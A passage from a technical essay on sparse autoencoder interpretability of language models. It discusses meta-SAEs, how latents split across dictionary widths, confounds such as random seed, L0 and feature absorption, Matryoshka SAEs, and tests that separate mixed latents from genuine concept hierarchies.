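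The clusters in this calculation are tidier than real ones, and cluster centres alone can't explain the Einstein example. Its meta-latents span different families. One links Einstein to other scientists, another to German words, and another to words that start with E. These links are better evidence for shared parts than the overall percentage is.

The unexplained 45 per cent could be further shared parts that the meta-SAE had no room for, or content specific to each latent. Training a wider meta-SAE wouldn't easily settle this, because one with 49,152 meta-latents could copy every direction and explain all the variance with one active meta-latent per direction, whatever the directions contained.

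### How much the labels show

The five-way test is less demanding than the gap between 73 and 20 per cent suggests, because a single recognisable theme is often enough to pick the right answer from random alternatives. "Sports" would usually identify the rugby latent, even if its other meta-latents had nothing to do with rugby. Using other sports latents as the wrong answers would test the whole decomposition. GPT-4o-mini also wrote each meta-latent's explanation from the latents that use it, including the one under test, which leaks some information about the answer. An average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents, so this probably made little difference in most cases.

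Sensible labels may also be easy to obtain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores of this general kind fail to separate trained language models from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with baselines in which some components stay frozen. The trained SAEs did not do substantially better, even when a classifier could use the five latents that best predicted a concept. Neither result concerns meta-SAEs, but both are reasons to use a stronger baseline than random guessing before treating a readable list of parts as a discovery about the network.

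### Parts of a concept, or its usual company

A more basic problem is that a latent's decoder direction includes whatever regularly accompanies its concept. Suppose the network has a dedicated direction for Einstein and also represents his profession and nationality whenever he is mentioned:

$$x = w_{\text{Einstein}} + w_{\text{scientist}} + w_{\text{German}} + \dots$$

If a single latent must reconstruct this activation, its best direction is the whole sum. A meta-SAE would then learn "scientist" and "German", because many other latents share them. It would leave out $w_{\text{Einstein}}$, because only one latent uses that direction and the meta-SAE has only 2,304 latents of its own. The result would look like the published decomposition, even though the network had a separate unit for Einstein.

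Some of the other examples look more like context than meaning. Californian cities are not part of what an operating system is, though texts about Android presumably mention them often, and Ireland is not part of rugby in general. These latents probably have mixed directions, but this doesn't make them combination latents. A combination latent for "German", "famous", "scientist" and "starts with E" ought to fire on Manfred Eigen, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. If the latent fires only on Einstein, the listed parts don't fully describe it.

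Even a perfect decomposition would not show that the network uses the parts separately. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrates this with two colours and two shapes. These make four combinations, so a dictionary of four latents could represent either the four basic concepts or the four combinations. Sparsity favours the combinations, because each coloured shape then activates one latent instead of two. But if later layers read colour and shape independently, the model's features are colour and shape. The activations alone can't show this, because they would be the same if later layers responded to each coloured shape as a whole.

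The position of a direction can also be useful to the network. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that even an SAE with perfect reconstruction and perfectly labelled latents would not explain why each direction lies where it does. Perhaps the network places the Einstein direction near those of other scientists so that later layers can treat them alike. The Einstein direction would then be partly predictable from its neighbours without being just a combination of them.

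Changing the parts and observing the model's output gives more direct evidence. Members of the meta-SAE team tried this informally with GPT-2. When they replaced the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris, the model's preferred answers about Tokyo's country, continent, language and currency all changed. By altering only some of the meta-latents, they could get the model to give Tokyo's language as French and its currency as the euro while still placing it in Japan. The parts can therefore have partly separate effects. However, the team found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and the labels did not reliably indicate what the parts did. For example, a meta-latent for words containing "-us" could also make the model place Tokyo in France.

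### Penalising latents that are easy to rebuild

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the diagnosis in training: an SAE and a meta-SAE were trained together, and the SAE was penalised whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild one of the SAE's decoder directions. In the main experiment, on GPT-2 large, the SAE had 20,480 latents and the meta-SAE had 1,800 meta-latents. The baseline was an SAE of the same width trained without the penalty.

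The best setting lowered the average strength of the correlation between two latents' firing by 7.5 per cent and raised an automatic interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. But only 51.6 per cent of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. With the strongest penalty, the correlations became stronger than in the ordinary SAE, and the error rose by 13 to 20 per cent. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data. If so, a latent that is easy to rebuild does not always need taking apart, and he allows that "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent.

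One of his examples is a latent for the word "too". In the ordinary SAE it covered both "excessively" and "also", while the penalised SAE had a latent for each meaning. But the two new latents still fired on some of the same tokens. Their firing had correlations of 0.710 and 0.799 with that of the old latent, which is possible only if the new latents' correlation with each other is at least 0.14. The old latent's interpretability score was 0.727, while the new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174.

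### Does a yellow shovel keep its shovel latents?

Combination latents should also affect which latents switch off. If a dictionary has separate latents for "yellow" and "shovel", adding "yellow" before "shovel" should switch on the "yellow" latents and leave the "shovel" latents on. If it has a latent for "yellow shovel", that latent may replace some of the separate ones.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by giving each of 200 nouns up to five adjectives and recording which latents fired on the noun itself. They mainly used the small language model Gemma 3 270M and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. In synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs had kept the old latents and added new ones. In the language model, however, adding compatible adjectives turned off latents that had been active for the bare noun. Bolik and colleagues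 conclude that latents don't combine like items in a bag.

This fits the broad-unit reading, but it has another explanation. A language model updates its representation of a noun based on the words before it, so the activation for "shovel" after "yellow" may differ from the earlier one by more than an added colour. Latents could then switch off without any combination latent replacing them.

### Decomposition in the opposite direction

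The latents of a small dictionary can also be rebuilt from those of a large one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. They treated the widest SAE's latents as provisional basic units and expressed the narrower SAEs' latents as sums of them. One latent from a 4,096-latent SAE decomposed into the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, combined mathematical transformations and the idea of change. Since the latents of either dictionary can be approximated with those of the other, a successful decomposition doesn't show which dictionary has the basic units.

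Peng and colleagues propose that each reading can be right at a different dictionary width. In their theory, a narrow dictionary has one latent for a whole family, a wider one has latents that each combine the general concept with one subcase, and a still wider one has separate latents for the general concept and the subcases. Their example is a latent for the prefix "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table shows the share of texts with that prefix on which the most general "a" latent fired.

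| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents covered most texts with each of these prefixes, and each of their directions contained some of the general "a" direction. At 131,072, the general latent had returned alongside the specific ones, and the specific directions had become almost perpendicular. Across two-letter prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. One would expect this if the descendants at middle widths had been composite and later lost their shared part.

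But the limit on active latents also rose with width, from 32 at a width of 2,048 to 64 at 32,768 and 128 at 131,072. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the larger limit, the general latent no longer disappeared at middle widths. The composite descendants may therefore have come mainly from allowing too few active latents. Dorrell's proof that nested latents are unstable doesn't directly apply to TopK SAEs like these, so the return of the general latent doesn't contradict it.

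The experiment also can't confirm that the latents of the widest SAE are the network's own units. Their directions are assumed to be basic, and this can't be tested by examining how later layers use them, because a text embedding is the model's final output.

### One split, read both ways

The latent for "the" in mathematical prose, for example, had narrower relatives that included one for physics, which promoted "Lagrangian", and one for abstract algebra.

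The network may have a dedicated unit for each pairing of "the" with a topic (the fine-unit reading). Or it may represent the word and the topic separately and add them (the broad-unit reading), in which case the small dictionary's latent for "the" was closer to a basic unit. Finding "the" and "physics" inside a descendant with a meta-SAE would not show which reading is right, because even a dedicated unit might point partly in the directions of both.

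Testing whether a topic direction taken from one word works on another would decide the question. One could average the activations on "of" in physics texts, subtract the average on "of" in algebra texts, and add the difference to the activation on "the" in an algebra text. If the network reads word and topic separately, this should promote "Lagrangian" about as much as a real physics context does. If it has a dedicated unit for "the" in physics, the effect should be much smaller, because the difference came from a word that doesn't activate that unit.

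The comparison needs a control that uses the difference taken from "the" itself. If the control makes "Lagrangian" 50 times as likely and the difference taken from "of" makes it 45 times as likely, the descendants are probably the composite latents. If the difference from "of" makes "Lagrangian" only 5 times as likely, the network treats "the" in physics as more than the sum of a word and a topic, and there is a stronger case for treating the finer latent as a unit.

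## Which other differences between two dictionaries can look like a split?

Two SAEs of different widths usually also start training from different random weights, and their L0 may differ. In either one, a specific latent may have taken over part of a general latent's role. Any of these differences can make a parent latent appear to have descendants it doesn't have, or hide real ones.

### Different starting weights

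The starting weights depend on a random number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, measures the seed's effect. They trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs of about 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent of their latents.

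Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its written explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 for how well it identified the inputs that made the latent fire. Its partner in the second SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.27. If the second SAE had been wider, a researcher could easily have concluded that the extra width had split the legal latent.

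Other SAEs vary much less between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in narrower dictionaries, with fewer active latents, after longer training, and in ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues' figure of 94 per cent for GPT-2 SAEs of equal width is at the high end of the range. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that training was robust across two seeds, even though the seed set both the text samples and the starting weights. A baseline from one kind of SAE therefore can't be applied to another.

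Latents also vary widely around the average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, differing only in their seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The mean share was about 0.75, but most latents recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. Those that almost never recurred fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for those that nearly always did. Descendants usually fire less often than their parent, so the list of descendants may well vary more between runs than the parent does.

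Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost as well on other runs. But by one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupy about 60 per cent of the full space, so we learn little about any single latent from knowing the region.

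Two dictionaries can divide the same ring, like the one for the months, at different points, and this can look like a split. Suppose one SAE covers a ring with four latents, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second SAE of the same width covers it with four at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each latent in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with two latents in the second. At a threshold of 0.70, all four appear to have split in two, although neither dictionary is finer than the other.

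The first control for any comparison of widths is therefore a second SAE of the same width, trained with a new seed. If 8 per cent of parent latents have two or more matches in this second SAE and 30 per cent do in an SAE twice as wide, only about 22 percentage points can be attributed to width. The wider SAE also needs to be trained with several seeds, because overlap between seeds tends to fall as width grows.

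Repeated runs also help to interpret the absence of an individual parent latent. If the parent recurs in half of the runs at its own width, its absence from one wide dictionary could easily be chance. If it recurs in 95 per cent of them and is missing from three wide dictionaries, chance is an unlikely explanation, because three such absences would have a probability of about one in 8,000.

### A different number of active latents

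An SAE that allows more latents to fire can keep a general latent active alongside a specific one, while a tighter limit often leaves room for only one of them. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured this difference using published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a spelling task. Each general concept covered all tokens that start with a given letter, such as "s". For each letter, they identified parent latents by how well each latent's encoder matched the letter's direction. They called any other latent a child if at least half the tokens it fired on started with that letter.

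The table gives averages over the letters for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The last row counts possible descendants of the letter latents in a narrower SAE, which has about 4,000 latents and the same L0. A latent in the wider SAE counts as a possible descendant if it fires mostly on tokens where those letter latents fire.

| Measure | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parent fires when a child fires | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
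| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Share of the main parent's firing that is on its letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Possible descendants (median) | 579 | 1,922 | 39,400 |

At an L0 of 40, the children often fire instead of the parent, and at 160 they nearly always fire with it. At 640, the main parent is so broad that it fires on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters. Most latents would overlap with it whatever they represented, so the 0.99 there doesn't indicate an even better hierarchy. The last row is inflated for the same reason. The increase in width is the same in every column, but the number of apparent descendants ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands.

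The direction of the error depends on which dictionary is sparser. If the wider one has a lower L0, its general latents tend to stop firing on subcases, which exaggerates the effect of width. If the wider one has a higher L0, its general latents tend to stay active, and one that would have split at the original L0 can look intact. The general latent for the prefix "a" that returned in Peng and colleagues' widest dictionary may be an example of this second case.

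Matching L0 controls for sparsity, but in this task width still mattered. At an L0 of 40, the chance that the parent fired with a child was 0.65 in the SAE with about 4,000 latents and 0.41 in the one with about 65,000. The share of tokens on which only a child fired rose from 2 to 35 per cent. The two dictionaries should also use the same sparsity method. In a ReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 187, the chance that the parent fired with a child was 0.65, far below the TopK figure at a similar L0.

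But comparing two dictionaries at equal L0 isn't always fair, because the best L0 can change with width. In the synthetic experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the best L0 was about 7.6 for an SAE with 25 latents, but an SAE with a latent for each of the 50 concepts would need 11. Training both at 7.6 would leave the wider SAE with too few active latents, so it would blend concepts that it had room to separate, while training both at 11 would move the narrower one further from its best L0. A split that appears at only one L0 may therefore come from a poor setting in one of the dictionaries, so it is safer to train each width at several values of L0.

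### Absorption

Absorption is harder to remove because width itself can cause it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the effect with the same spelling task in *A is for Absorption*. They trained a linear probe for each first letter, using labelled examples to find a direction in the activations that identifies the letter. They then looked for SAE latents that recognised the same letters.

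In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the probe correctly classified "short" as starting with S. Another latent, 1085, fired on variants of the word "short". Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe direction.

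Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this hidden part. Removing latent 1085's contribution reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent's. When they first took the probe direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the first-letter information had moved into the "short" latent, and the model used it there.

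The saving in sparsity explains why this happens. The proof by Chanin and colleagues uses the same decoder vectors as the two-latent construction by Shi and colleagues and adds encoder vectors, $e_1$ and $e_2$. With $w_1$ for the general concept, $w_2$ for the subcase and $\delta$ for the degree of absorption, the two latents are

$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \qquad\qquad e_2 = w_2, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

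As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction of $w_1 + w_2$ stays perfect, while total firing falls from 2 to 1 because the general latent stops firing. The proof lets the length of $d_2$ exceed 1. If the length must stay at 1, the specific latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and absorption still reduces total firing, but only from 2 to 1.41.

Training produced this solution in a small synthetic model with four concepts and four latents. The SAE learned each concept cleanly when all four were independent. But when one concept could occur only with another, the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the subcase was present. Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific one, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. When the subcase occurred without the general concept 5 per cent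 of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present.

Hedging therefore adds part of the second concept to both the encoder and the decoder of a general latent, whereas absorption adds a negative component of the subcase to only the encoder.

| Effect on the general latent | Subcase in the encoder | Subcase in the decoder | Firing on the subcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging of a subcase | positive | positive | normal |
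| Hedging of an anti-correlated concept | negative | negative | weaker |
| Absorption of a subcase | negative | none | weak or absent |

Diagnosing absorption requires finding a mismatch between the general latent's encoder and decoder along the direction of the particular subcase. A general mismatch isn't enough, since Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between encoder and decoder in an ordinary SAE. A second check is whether the specific latent's decoder contains some of the general direction, as it should under absorption, though its encoder need not.

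### A subcase that the parent seems never to have had

A gap in a general latent's firing can lead to the wrong conclusion about which concept it represents. Suppose a researcher uses the SAE with latent 6510 as the narrow dictionary and finds a latent for "short" in a wider one. Latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", so the two latents never fire together. If their decoder cosine is also near 0.12, it falls below a threshold of 0.7 or even 0.4. By either measure, the "short" latent has no parent, and "short" seems never to have belonged to the S concept, but the probe and the removal experiment contradict that.

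A latent in the larger dictionary can also fail to fire on some examples of the concept it otherwise tracks. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give an example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which were covered by separate latents. The sparsity objective can produce this separation even if the model treats "Lily" as a female name throughout. The fact that the general latent and the "Lily" latent never fire together is therefore not enough to show that the original latent mixed two unrelated things.

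To avoid this mistake, one can run a probe for the general concept on the activations where the parent is inactive. If the probe detects the concept there, the SAE may have moved it to another latent. TopK SAEs allow a further check, because the encoder scores every latent before keeping only the strongest. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a child fired and the parent did not. With a limit of 20 active latents, the parent's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. The parent still partly responded to these tokens, but its score was too low to make the top 20. At limits of 80 and above, the parent was rarely close to the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900. This check is weaker in ReLU SAEs, because an inactive latent always has a score of zero or less.

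Latents that absorb a concept may not be subcases of it. Zhang and colleagues identified 7,067 absorbing latents across 31 SAEs and found none that fired mostly where the parent did. This follows partly from the definition, because a latent absorbs a concept by firing where the parent doesn't. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens these latents fired on did not start with the parent's letter. In one SAE, the parent for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and a latent for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. That latent also fired on "isStatic" and "RestController", so it overlaps with "starts with S" but isn't a subcase of it. A wider dictionary can therefore take tokens from a general latent without dividing its concept into subcases.

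### Extending a dictionary instead of replacing it

Some experiments avoid part of the problem by extending a trained dictionary instead of training a second one from scratch. To study hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training an unextended copy on the same tokens. Each old latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so it doesn't have to be matched to a counterpart. Any change that also appears in the copy came from the extra training, and the rest came from the new latents. The hedging degree summarises these changes in the decoder directions, but the same design can also be used to measure changes in encoders and firing.

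Hedging followed by absorption can still look like the separation of two unrelated concepts. Before the dictionary is extended, a general latent's decoder may include a small part of a subcase's direction because of hedging. Once the subcase has its own latent, the general latent can lose this part and, because of absorption, stop firing on the subcase. A latent that mixed two unrelated concepts would change in a similar way if a new latent took over one of them. The new latent's decoder is better evidence of which happened, because after absorption it should contain some of the general direction that the old latent kept, whereas it has no such reason to contain the other concept's direction if the two are unrelated.

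The limit on active latents can also change when the old latents fire. If a TopK SAE allows 40 active latents and the new ones take two of those places on average, the old latents have to fire 5 per cent less often in total. Some will stop firing on certain inputs only because they lost a place. Raising the limit to 42 would avoid this, but then the extended SAE and its copy would have different L0 values. Running both versions would show how much of the change depends on the limit.

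The design is also narrower than an ordinary comparison of widths, because it measures what a few new latents take over from one existing solution. An SAE trained from scratch at the larger width could reach a different solution, for example one without the general latent. Extending the same SAE several times, with different starting weights for the new latents, would show which changes depend on chance, but every run would still start from the old solution.

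### Training nested dictionaries together

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing width within one. The smallest uses the first latents in the list, the next uses those and some more, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

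where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For their main test on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Absorption then increases the reconstruction error of the smaller dictionaries. Suppose the latent for female words is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "Lily" is only in a larger one. If the latent for female words doesn't activate on "Lily", the larger dictionary can still reconstruct the activation, but the smallest lacks the female direction, so its error is larger. With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent instead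 of 72), and training took about 50 per cent longer.

The protection depends on where the boundaries lie. If the general and specific latents enter at the same width, every dictionary that contains one also contains the other, so the loss doesn't discourage absorption between them. A variant that draws new boundaries at random for each training batch should reduce this problem, but Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues preferred fixed boundaries for Gemma because those scored slightly better.

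Nesting doesn't remove hedging either, because the smallest dictionary is still narrow. In the earlier worked example of hedging, a single tied latent contained 0.30 times as much of the subcase's direction as of the general one. Suppose that latent forms the inner dictionary, the outer dictionary adds a second latent, and both reconstructions count equally. The outer dictionary can exactly reconstruct inputs that contain both concepts, so the blend doesn't improve its reconstruction of those inputs, and it makes reconstruction worse whenever the general concept occurs alone. With the same simplifications as before, the best blend falls from 0.30 to 0.16, so the general latent's direction is still mixed.

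The nested widths also can't substitute for a series of separately trained SAEs. The limit on active latents applies to the full dictionary, so L0, the number active on a typical input, is lower for the first 2,048 latents than for all 65,536. Because the larger dictionary contains the smaller one, a general latent can't be replaced by more specific latents, as the base64 latent was. A Matryoshka SAE can show which specific latents appear beneath a general latent that has to stay useful without them, but not what an ordinary SAE's latent would have become at a larger width.

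## Which tests separate unrelated meanings from subcases of one concept?

Even after matching a parent latent to its descendants and controlling for seed and L0, a researcher can't tell from firing alone whether the parent mixed two unrelated concepts. A mixed latent fires on the inputs of both concepts, just as a latent for a general concept fires on the inputs of its subcases, and a wider dictionary can divide either set of inputs neatly between two latents. The evidence has to come from what the inputs mean, where the latents' directions point, how the latents affect the output, and whether other SAEs group the same inputs.

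### Why firing overlap can't certify a family

Firing overlap can even pair a parent with unrelated latents. Plascencia cites *Tree SAE*, by Cao and colleagues, for this problem. One latent in their SAEs for GPT-2 small fired on about 20 per cent of tokens and had no interpretable meaning, but overlap alone would have made most of the sparser, interpretable latents its children.

The second example is latent 1343, which fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Three other latents fired almost only where it fired. Two fired on narrower time contexts, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which activated latent 1343 only weakly.

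To exclude such cases, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which the child $k$ fires. Let $w_k$ be the probe's direction, $d_k$ the child's decoder direction and $d_P$ the parent's. The reconstruction score is the smaller of two cosines:

$$\min\big(w_k \cdot d_k,\; w_k \cdot d_P\big)$$

The political latent scored far lower than the two time latents. But this score isn't enough by itself either, because the probe for a child that responds to "Monday" was more similar to a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore require both firing overlap and a high reconstruction score.

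A parent that passes both conditions contains the child's concept, but a mixed parent can also pass, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts is fairly similar to each. The political tokens still matter for judging latent 1343. The latent fires on them and they don't belong to a true child, so they count as part of its remainder.

### One description for every descendant

The description test starts with a single description of the parent, which must cover inputs from its whole range of activation without joining separate topics with "or". A judge, either a person or a language model, then marks which inputs in a set fit the description. One descendant fires on half of these inputs, and the parent is inactive on the other half. The researcher repeats this for each descendant and for the remainder. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent each time.

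If the parent latent represents one general concept, its description should score well on every descendant. If the parent mixes unrelated meanings, the description should score well on one descendant and close to 50 per cent on another. The combined score can be high even when the parent is mixed. For example, if the description scores 95 per cent on a descendant that covers 90 per cent of the parent's firing, and 50 per cent on the descendant that covers the rest, the combined score is 90.5 per cent.

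The inactive examples used to test a description of the parent latent should include near misses. Suppose the parent activates on Korean text and HTTP requests. The description "text other than English prose" covers both, and would look accurate if all the inactive examples were English prose. Adding French text and computer code on which the parent is inactive would show that the description is too broad.

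The "transform" latent that Peng and colleagues found would probably fail this test. It fired on the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which refers to the Transformers franchise without using the word. Its examples also include Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. A description based on the word "transform" would miss both. "Things that change form" would cover them but would fit electrical transformers badly.

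A description can also score well on all the descendants because they share a word. Levinson reports a latent that fired on both baked cookies and browser cookies. The description "the word 'cookies'" would score well on both senses, but "baked goods" would fail on browser cookies. The result therefore depends on whether the description is about a word or a meaning, so the researcher has to choose one before scoring.

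### Closer than a random group?

The similarity test takes the average cosine between every two descendants' directions and compares it with the same average for random groups. Each random group should have as many latents as there are descendants, and they should fire about as often. If $b$ of $N$ random groups are at least as similar as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The lowest possible p-value with 500 random groups is 0.002. The p-value should be low if the latent split into subcases of one concept, because subcases should share part of their direction. The descendants of a latent that mixed unrelated meanings should look like a random group.

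This comparison is unfair if the researcher chose the descendants by their similarity to the parent. Suppose each of $n$ descendants has a cosine of at least $a$ with the parent. Their average cosine with one another must then be at least

$$\frac{n a^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

For $a = 0.7$, the minimum is −0.02 for two descendants, 0.24 for three and 0.41 for seven. Seven descendants chosen this way would score higher than almost any random group, regardless of their meanings. Choosing them by firing overlap avoids this problem, as does applying the same selection rule to the random groups.

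Descendants can be related even when their similarity is low. A wide dictionary may keep a general latent that fires alongside the specific ones, which then don't need to contain the shared direction. *Tree SAE* reports that in one TopK SAE, the average absolute cosine between parents and children was only 0.06, although the parent was active whenever the child was. In such cases it is better to compare the average activation vectors on each descendant's inputs, after subtracting the average over all inputs, because these vectors include the general latent's contribution.

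### HiPACE and random siblings

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, applied a comparison of this kind to many families at once. They began with a theory of when one latent should represent a whole family. Let $v$ be a direction that the family shares, and let each subcase have the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

where the directions $r_i$ are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. All have length one, and $\alpha$ determines how much the subcases differ. If $k$ subcases are present in an input, their directions add up.

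Suppose that every active latent costs $\lambda$, however strongly it fires. With a latent for each subcase, the SAE reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. With only a latent for the family, it pays $\lambda$ once but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.50 when two subcases are present and 0.33 when four are. When only one is present, the family latent is never cheaper. A token that names a day usually names just one, so the threshold can't explain why a small dictionary has a single weekday latent. A shortage of latents can. (Zhang and colleagues call this kind of merging "absorption", which is different from the gaps in a general latent's firing discussed above.)

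The formula also implies that similar subcases merge most easily. If we rescale the subcases to length one and write $c$ for the cosine between any two, the threshold becomes $(1-c)\,k/(k-1)$. With two subcases present, it is 0.4 for $c = 0.8$ and 1.8 for $c = 0.1$, so a penalty of 1 per active latent would merge the first pair but not the second. A latent merged by this kind of penalty is therefore more likely to be a general latent than a mixture of unrelated concepts.

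In synthetic data, the predicted threshold was within 6 per cent of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this check compared the losses of the two strategies directly, without training any SAEs. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the results were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a latent for the whole family alongside latents for what was specific to each subcase.

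They then studied public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. For each family, they measured how well the SAE's decoder directions matched a direction for the whole family, then subtracted the average match for its members. The theory predicts a larger gap in families with a lower merging threshold, so the two should be negatively correlated.

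| Layer | Correlation in the 50 families used to choose the measure | Correlation in new families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 (41 families) |

These correlations control for family size. Zhang and colleagues then replaced each family's members with members of other families, and repeated this 500 times. None of the random regroupings gave as strong a correlation at either layer. Another measure they tried at layer 11 failed this test because it did not clearly differ from the random groups ($p = 0.108$).

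The evidence has some weaknesses. The preregistered measure, which looked at the strongest latent on individual prompts, failed. Its correlation was +0.41 instead of the required −0.6 or lower, largely because it depended on family size. The successful measures were developed afterwards, though they were fixed before the new families were scored. The random siblings also didn't match the real ones in word frequency or spelling, and the experiment used one width at a time. It shows that human categories are detectable in an SAE's geometry, which supports using random siblings as a baseline, but it doesn't show whether any particular parent was mixed.

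### What the directions have in common

The direction test first rebuilds the parent latent's direction as a weighted sum of its descendants' directions, with no negative weights. A poor fit suggests that the parent contained something the descendants lack. A good fit doesn't show whether the parent mixed unrelated meanings or covered subcases of one concept. Two perpendicular descendants can perfectly rebuild a parent that mixed them equally, and latents for the seven days of the week can also rebuild a parent that is their average.

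A more useful test is to leave out one descendant, average the directions of the rest, and compute the cosine between that average and the direction left out. If seven subcases all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.65 with the average of the other six, compared with zero if all seven directions are perpendicular.

Comparing each descendant with the average of the others can also identify a single outlier. Suppose a parent has descendants for Monday, Tuesday and Korean text, where the two days have a cosine of 0.5 and Korean is perpendicular to both. The Korean latent has a cosine of zero with the average of the days, while each day has a cosine of 0.35 with the average of the other two latents. The average over all pairs, 0.17, would not show which latent was the outlier.

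The prefix latents from Peng and colleagues show how large a shared part can be in a real SAE. At a width of 2,048, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each had a weight of 0.34 to 0.36 on the general "a" direction and 0.79 to 0.85 on its own specific direction.

However, the components of a latent's direction may not match the inputs that activate it. The direction of the "transform" latent included a latent for the general idea of change, but many inputs that activated the change latent didn't activate the "transform" latent. A researcher who relied on the direction would list a meaning that mostly didn't activate the "transform" latent.

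The test also fails if all the descendants keep the parent's direction, as in the clean split modelled by Suvorikova and colleagues. That split can divide the inputs arbitrarily, so the descendants would look closely related even if one fired on Korean and another on HTTP requests.

### Effects on the output

The output test changes the activation vector and measures what happens to the model's predictions. To remove latent $i$, one subtracts its contribution:

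$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

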